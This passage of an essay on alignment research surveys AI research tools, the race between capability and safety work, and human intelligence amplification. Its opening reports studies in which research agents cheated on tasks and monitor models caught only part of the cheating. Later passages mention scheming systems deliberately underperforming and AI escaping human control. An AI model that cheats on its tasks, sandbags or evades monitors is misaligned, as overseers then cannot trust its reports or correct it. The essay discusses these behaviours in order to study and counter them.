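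This is reassuring about the cheating that the monitor caught, but it may have missed some. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested how well language models can find cheating in 169 recordings of agents doing machine learning research. A typical recording contained 264 commands, only one of which was part of the cheating. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 5, found an average of 73 per cent of the cheating commands, and about 30 per cent of the commands it flagged were not cheating. People or models had planted most of the cheating, and every recording contained some, so these rates may not apply to Chen and colleagues' monitor, but they suggest that 39 is a minimum. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

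### Questions without a score

The main objection to Leike's plan, which Chen and colleagues accept, is that somebody has to make the tests before agents can improve their scores on them. Some failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test. Others may appear only after days of work, which would make each trial too slow for an agent to try a hundred methods. Capabilities research could then outpace alignment research because its results are easier to measure.

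For the ten failures, tests chosen in advance decided whether a method worked. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to open-ended research, where people have to judge the work themselves. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even a task that seems clear-cut can involve such judgements. An agent that probes a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario, how to interpret what the model does and how to present the results. These choices affect larger judgements, such as whether the experiment was valid.

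Agents might learn to make the tests themselves. Li and colleagues gave an agent based on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 different amounts of human direction in creating tests of research ability. In one test, an AI model judges whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. Another measures whether a model can avoid proposing ideas that have already failed. The table gives the scores of Claude Opus 5, which took no part in making the tests. A lower score means a harder test.

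| Human direction | Author replies | Failed ideas |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence on what to test | 83.1 | 90.7 |
| Detailed instructions and a chosen set of sources | 65.9 | 84.4 |

With no direction, the agent chose its own subject and produced a test on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98. For a smaller model that also took no part, the author-reply test built with one sentence of direction was no harder than the undirected test, while detailed direction roughly halved the score. In a third project, the agent stopped making progress after five rounds. Li and colleagues continued it both with three concrete human instructions and with none, and the version with instructions became much harder.

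A test can be hard because it is broken, so a judge model checked each version for validity. The judge was also Muse Spark 1.1, so it may have made the same mistakes as the agent. The researchers supplied both detailed instructions and selected sources, so it isn't clear which helped more, and the undirected result comes from a single run. But the results fit with those of Chen and colleagues. Human direction added nothing when the tests already existed and the agents only had to find a method, but it helped a good deal when the agents had to decide what makes a good test.

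The direction also had to be specific, and giving specific direction requires much of the work that Wentworth describes as slow. A researcher who could write detailed instructions for a test of honesty and choose the right evidence would already have operationalised a large part of the problem.

Li and colleagues favour "co-improvement", in which agents and people get better at research together, over agents that improve alone. As a step towards this, they trained models with simulated users who clarify requests, change their minds and point out errors. On programming problems that unfold over several turns of conversation, a small model's success rate rose from 23.0 to 43.2 per cent, and a larger one's from 37.2 to 50.6 per cent. These figures measure how well the model responds to a user. Testing whether the user reasons better as a result would require an experiment in which real people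 had to answer a question for themselves.

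## Which augmentations would still be needed

Current tools help alignment researchers most after somebody has decided what counts as success. They help much less with defining a problem, judging an argument that no experiment can settle, or drawing conclusions from a large body of evidence. Anyone who builds a better tool for these tasks also needs a way to test whether it works.

### Five tools and how to test them

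| Tool | What the researcher supplies | What the tool returns | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition tester | A vague idea, a draft definition and a few clear cases | Cases the definition gets wrong, the part at fault, and possible repairs with their costs | Definitions written with it get more cases right, from a set that another group kept hidden |
| Argument judge | An argument that nobody can test yet | The weakest step, and the probability that the argument fails | Its error rate is as low as its makers claim, on planted flaws and on arguments that experiments later settle |
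| Evidence combiner | Study results and the assumptions behind each | An overall probability, and the assumption most worth testing | Its probabilities are calibrated on models whose hidden behaviour the testers know |
| Advice filter | Advice from several AI systems, any of which may be dishonest | Only the advice that the researcher can check, or that would do little harm if wrong | Users do better than alone when one adviser is honest, and no worse when none is |
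| Teaching interface | The researcher's own attempt at a problem | Objections, hints and cases to try, before any answer | Months later, users do better without it than colleagues who had an ordinary assistant |

The definition tester would address Wentworth's complaint about theorem provers by showing how a definition fails. If a researcher defined a deceptive reply as one that contradicts what the model has worked out internally, the tool would return a reply that is true but misleading, and explain that the definition fails because it covers only whether statements are true. It might propose counting as deceptive any reply that the model chose because it would give the user a false belief. Researchers would then have to find out why the model chose a reply, which is probably harder than finding out what it had worked out.

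To test the tool, one group could write 50 cases and hide them while other researchers, half of them using the tool, define deception. If the definitions written with the tool classify an average of 42 cases correctly, compared with 33 for the others, the tool helps. But the hidden cases only cover problems their writers thought of, so some of the writers should come from outside the field.

Measuring the argument judge's error rate would take many arguments. If it made no mistakes on 300, its makers could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on similar arguments was below about 1 per cent. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 arguments, again with no mistakes. They could start with the 1,461 arguments that Cooper and colleagues rated, but this would measure the judge's agreement with the raters, who can also be wrong. Arguments that experiments have since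 settled would be better, but there are few of them, and a model's training data may include the results. Researchers could also record the judge's verdicts on unsettled arguments now and score them as results come in.

People will have to rely on some arguments that have not had such a test. Carlsmith distinguishes between checking a piece of work and checking the process that produced it. People who read a colleague's paper do both, because they usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. They have less evidence that an AI system is trying to get it right. To gather more, researchers could study how the judge's accuracy changes as questions become harder to check, and examine its internals for signs that it handles uncheckable questions differently.

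The evidence combiner addresses the problem of studies that share an assumption. In the earlier example, ten such studies left a 9 per cent chance that an agent was scheming, and more such studies would not have helped. But one test that cut the chance that the assumption was wrong from 10 to 1 per cent would lower the estimate to about 1 per cent. A tool that picked out that assumption would be more useful than a hundred more of those studies. However, researchers have to list their assumptions first, and they may not notice the ones that everybody shares.

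The advice filter has to work for users who don't know whether any adviser is honest. Users could avoid harm by ignoring all advice, so the test also requires them to gain from an honest adviser. Chess positions with a known best move would allow thousands of trials. In research, the filter could let through little advice on questions people are bad at judging. Carlsmith thinks getting alignment research from scheming systems would require strong checks on their work, ways to stop them from deliberately underperforming, and limits on what else they can do. He finds this prospect frightening and would rely on it only as a temporary measure, preferably for experimental work.

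The teaching interface has the clearest precedent, since the Turkish pupils who got hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss of skill that an ordinary assistant caused. A research tool should go further and improve its users' skills. It would probably slow them down at first, so a company that judged it by short-term output would reject it.

### Who is working on them

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that people worried about threats to humanity's survival or long-term future should speed up the development of helpful AI tools instead of waiting for the market to provide them. It groups these tools into three kinds. Some would improve people's understanding, for example by forecasting, checking facts or helping with philosophical questions. Others would help groups reach agreements and verify that everyone keeps to them.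 The rest would target particular dangers, for example by automating alignment research.

Several of Forethought's suggestions would help build the tools in the table. It suggests collecting datasets of mistakes that people have identified, which could train or test an argument judge. It also suggests that researchers save their working notes and conversations, since a finished paper rarely shows how its author arrived at a definition. Another suggestion is a database that updates everything that depends on a new finding and highlights where a strategy may need rethinking. This is close to an evidence combiner, although someone would still have to record which conclusions depend on which assumptions.

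Forethought thinks around 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should already be making such tools a focus. It argues that even a few months' lead could matter if it meant a protective tool arrived before the danger it protects against. These are proposals, and Forethought gives no measurements of how much the tools would improve anyone's reasoning. *AI tools for strategic awareness* introduces Forethought's later design sketches for tools that would give people a more accurate view of their situation.

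In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered participants $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend 12 weeks on pilot projects in coordination and "epistemics", meaning how people form and check their beliefs. That is long enough to make a prototype, but not to find out whether its users still reason better months later. Nicholas Kees Dupuis, who co-wrote the proposal for cyborgs, has since founded Mosaic Labs with Sofia Vanhanen. They are developing Nexus, a discussion platform meant to help groups reason together.

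Most of these projects aim to help the general public think better, while the tools in the table are for a few hundred specialists with an unusual problem. A fact-checker needs established facts, and few exist about the honesty of superhuman systems. Forecasting tools may be more relevant, because their makers can score them on events that happen soon and learn something about how far to trust their forecasts of later ones.

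### When the same tools speed up capability research

Capabilities researchers, like alignment researchers, have to define concepts, judge arguments and combine evidence. They have more money and staff, and may gain more from the same tool because more of their work can be scored. A tool built for alignment research could therefore make the world less safe.

Suppose that, without new tools, it would take 12 years to build an AI system that could escape human control, and eight years to learn how to make such a system safe. The safety work would finish four years early. Now suppose new tools make capability research three times faster and safety research one and a half times faster. The dangerous system would arrive after four years (12 ÷ 3), but the safety work would take five years and four months (8 ÷ 1.5), finishing 16 months late.

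The number of years is invented, but the result doesn't depend on it. At these two speeds, safety researchers get half as much done before the dangerous system arrives as they would have without the tools (1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5).

The table shows how different responses would change the outcome, counting from the day safety researchers get the tools.

| Who gets which tools | Dangerous system arrives after | Safety work finished after |
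|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets new tools | 12 years | 8 years |
| Everybody gets the same tools | 4 years | 5 years 4 months |
| Safety researchers also get special tools that raise their speed to 2.5 times | 4 years | 3 years 2 months |
| Capability researchers adopt the tools one year later | 4 years 8 months | 5 years 4 months |
| Capability researchers adopt the tools two years later | 5 years 4 months | 5 years 4 months |
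| Only safety researchers ever get the tools | 12 years | 5 years 4 months |

Companies are already building general-purpose tools. If everybody is going to get those anyway, a tool that helps only safety research is a pure gain. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that some tools, such as automated negotiators, are so far from the core of AI research that they would hardly speed it up. For tools that would speed it up, it recommends weighing the benefit of having them sooner against the benefit of powerful AI arriving later.

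An advice filter is most useful to people who distrust their AI systems, and an evidence combiner built around scheming would do little to make a model more capable. But a definition tester or an argument judge would help almost any researcher, so this reply is weakest for the tools that address Wentworth's bottleneck.

Safety researchers could also adopt general tools earlier. Forethought advises them to try AI tools before they are clearly worth the effort, write down their procedures, and collect examples of good work. In the table, a one-year head start halves the delay and a two-year head start removes it. However, companies usually give their own staff access to a new model first, then release it to everyone else on the same day, so safety researchers would have to gain their lead through preparation.

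Restricted release gives the best figures, but it works only if a group keeps its tool to itself and nobody else invents the same thing. Forethought points out that a breakthrough takes only one developer, so technology is easy to advance and hard to hold back. Secrecy also hinders safety research, because outsiders cannot repeat a test on a tool they don't have.

There is also a case for releasing these tools openly. The essay series *Intelligence Curse* argues for spreading human-augmenting AI as widely as possible, partly to keep control of the AI economy from concentrating in a few hands. Regulators, journalists and independent critics would get the same tools as the AI companies and could use them to find flaws in the companies' safety claims. This would help only if they adopted the tools about as fast as the companies did, which seems unlikely without funding. The case is strongest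 for an evidence combiner, which outsiders could use to check a company's risk estimate, and weakest for a tool that quickly suggests new lines of AI research.

### Making people themselves more capable

Some people think that tools won't be enough, because their users still have to do the hardest thinking. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who guesses that unenhanced researchers given a hundred years would settle on something that sounded like a solution but wasn't one.

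Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares explain this view in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think alignment is solvable, but that researchers who believe they have solved it are not reliably right, much as alchemists sincerely believed they were close to making gold. Einstein found general relativity with little evidence to guide him, and they suggest that people one or two steps beyond him might notice their own rationalisations and stop being systematically overconfident.

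This is speculative, because nobody has observed such people. Brilliant scientists also get attached to bad theories, and it isn't obvious that more intelligence would cure this.

Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* uses "enhanced human labor" to mean human work of much higher quality than is available today. It could come from changes to people's biology, devices connected to the brain, or whole brain emulation, which is running a working copy of a person's brain on a computer. Unlike a biological brain, an emulation could think fast and run in many copies, as AI can.

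The supposed advantage of enhanced people over AI is that they would have human motivations by default. Developers have to give an AI system its values through training and then find out whether they succeeded. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky and Soares's call for collaborators, adds that people can usually follow each other's reasoning and have some ability to tell who is kind.

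Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification and writes as tsvibt, surveyed the methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). His goal is to create many people seven standard deviations above average in cognitive ability, a level about one person in a trillion would reach by chance.

| Method | How it would work | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
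| Brain emulation | Scan a brain, simulate it and improve the software | Slow processes in neurons are poorly understood, and a partial success could produce dangerous AI |
| Gene editing in adults | Change genes in living brain cells | Delivery is difficult, editing can damage DNA, and much of the brain's development is over |
| Germline engineering | Start a pregnancy from a cell with many gene variants linked to intelligence | Nobody can yet reliably put such a cell into the right state for healthy development, and the child has to grow up |
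| Brain implants | Connect brain areas, or two people's brains, electronically | Implants have under 10,000 connections where over a million may be necessary, and electrodes kill neurons |
| Neuron transplants | Add more than 100 million lab-grown neurons | The surgery is risky, and the new neurons may not connect usefully |
| Tools and methods for thinking | Improve software, habits of thought or the organisation of groups | People can't observe or fully understand the thinking they want to improve |

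The last row covers most of what people have meant by augmentation since Bush and Engelbart. Benson-Tilsen considers such aids too weak, and his only comment on language models as a method is "no". Models have improved a lot since 2024, but he was also applying a far higher standard than whether a tool can help a researcher find the flaw in a definition.

He thinks germline engineering is the method that will work. Existing genetic scores explain more than 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, so the correlation between score and IQ is about a third (the square root of 0.12 is 0.35). If engineers could raise a child's genetic score by ten standard deviations, the child's expected IQ would rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. This estimate assumes that the relationship holds at scores far above any living person's, which nobody can check yet.

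Even then, the average enhanced child would be at a level that about one person in 2,000 reaches today. If enhanced people varied as much as everyone else, about one in 9,000 of them would reach seven standard deviations above today's average. The plan therefore depends on enhancing many children, and a few of the most capable would also need good judgement and an interest in alignment.

### Objections to enhancement

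"Human values by default" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. *3. Uploading*, an essay on the ethics of emulated people, argues that emulations would not be aligned with humanity, or even with each other, because humans aren't aligned with other humans. A very capable person could want power, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it is reasonable to worry about a power grab. As safeguards, they propose starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and putting them in a well-designed institution. Designing that institution is a serious difficulty, since people already struggle to design ones that restrain ordinary leaders.

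Emulation could also change the values it starts with. Benson-Tilsen points out that engineers might make mistakes in emulating the parts of the brain that shape what people care about, because those parts are more varied and harder to model. Carl Shulman warns in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that even if every copy were perfect, competition could favour groups whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group.

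The objection about capability research applies to people as well as tools. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen lists ways amplifying intelligence could increase the danger, though he doubts some of them. Smarter people would most help fields that lack good ideas, including speculative research on new kinds of AI, which is hard to regulate because it needs few resources. Passing regulations depends more on persuasion and negotiation, so it might speed up less. AI companies also have the money to recruit the most talented people.

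His earlier post, *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), gives arguments for the other side. Almost nobody thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the best one. Good outcomes also seem to need more understanding than bad ones, particularly if humanity gets only one attempt. Smarter AI researchers might also recognise the danger and stop.

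The argument from coincidence shows only that some change in intelligence would probably help, not that a large increase would arrive in time or go to the right people. The argument about understanding is better, but it concerns how much thinking safety requires in total. If capability research needs less thinking and gets as much of the extra talent, it could still finish before safety research does.

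Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because he thinks choosing who gets it would be impractical and hard to justify. He also argues that wide access would strengthen the majority who don't want anyone to take such risks, and that restricting access might let a small group escape society's control.

### The problem of time

A commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* objects that an enhanced child would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Benson-Tilsen concedes in *FAQ: isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026) that germline engineering is almost useless if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within 15 years. By AGI he means AI that could probably take over the world. Methods for adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but he expects them to take decades too. Each experiment could last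 months or years, and there is no large body of data on what makes an adult brain work better.

Emulation might come sooner. A commenter on his survey cites a prediction market estimate of a 48 per cent chance of brain emulation by 2039. Such markets are weak evidence about distant events, because traders prefer bets that pay out soon.

Current forecasts for AGI range from the next few years to the middle of the century or later. If germline engineering becomes usable in ten years and the first children need another 22 to become researchers, they would start work in 32 years. The table shows the chance that AGI will not have arrived by then, for different yearly chances of arrival. The last column, which follows Benson-Tilsen's method for valuing faster progress, gives the chance that AGI arrives between 40 and 50 years from now. This is the risk avoided if enhancement solves the problem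 in 40 years instead of 50.

| Chance of AGI each year | Median wait | No AGI after 32 years | Risk avoided by succeeding in 40 years, not 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 years | 3% | 1 percentage point |
| 5% | 14 years | 19% | 5 percentage points |
| 2% | 34 years | 52% | 8 percentage points |

Benson-Tilsen argues that even one percentage point is valuable when the risk is human extinction, and that very few people work on enhancement. But the last column assumes that AGI would otherwise be fatal and that enhanced people would certainly prevent that. If they had a one-in-four chance of preventing it, the gains would be a quarter as large.

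Yudkowsky and Soares would first shut down the development of more powerful AI, then give enhanced researchers years or decades to work, so they don't offer enhancement as a plan for 2028 or 2032. Benson-Tilsen adds that something needs to be happening during a pause, and that bringing a solution forward by a year helps as much as extending the pause by a year. Carlsmith supports careful work on enhancement, but fears that it would require a longer pause than governments and companies would accept. He has also considered using AI to develop emulation quickly so that emulated people could do the alignment research, but finds that no more comforting than automating the research directly.
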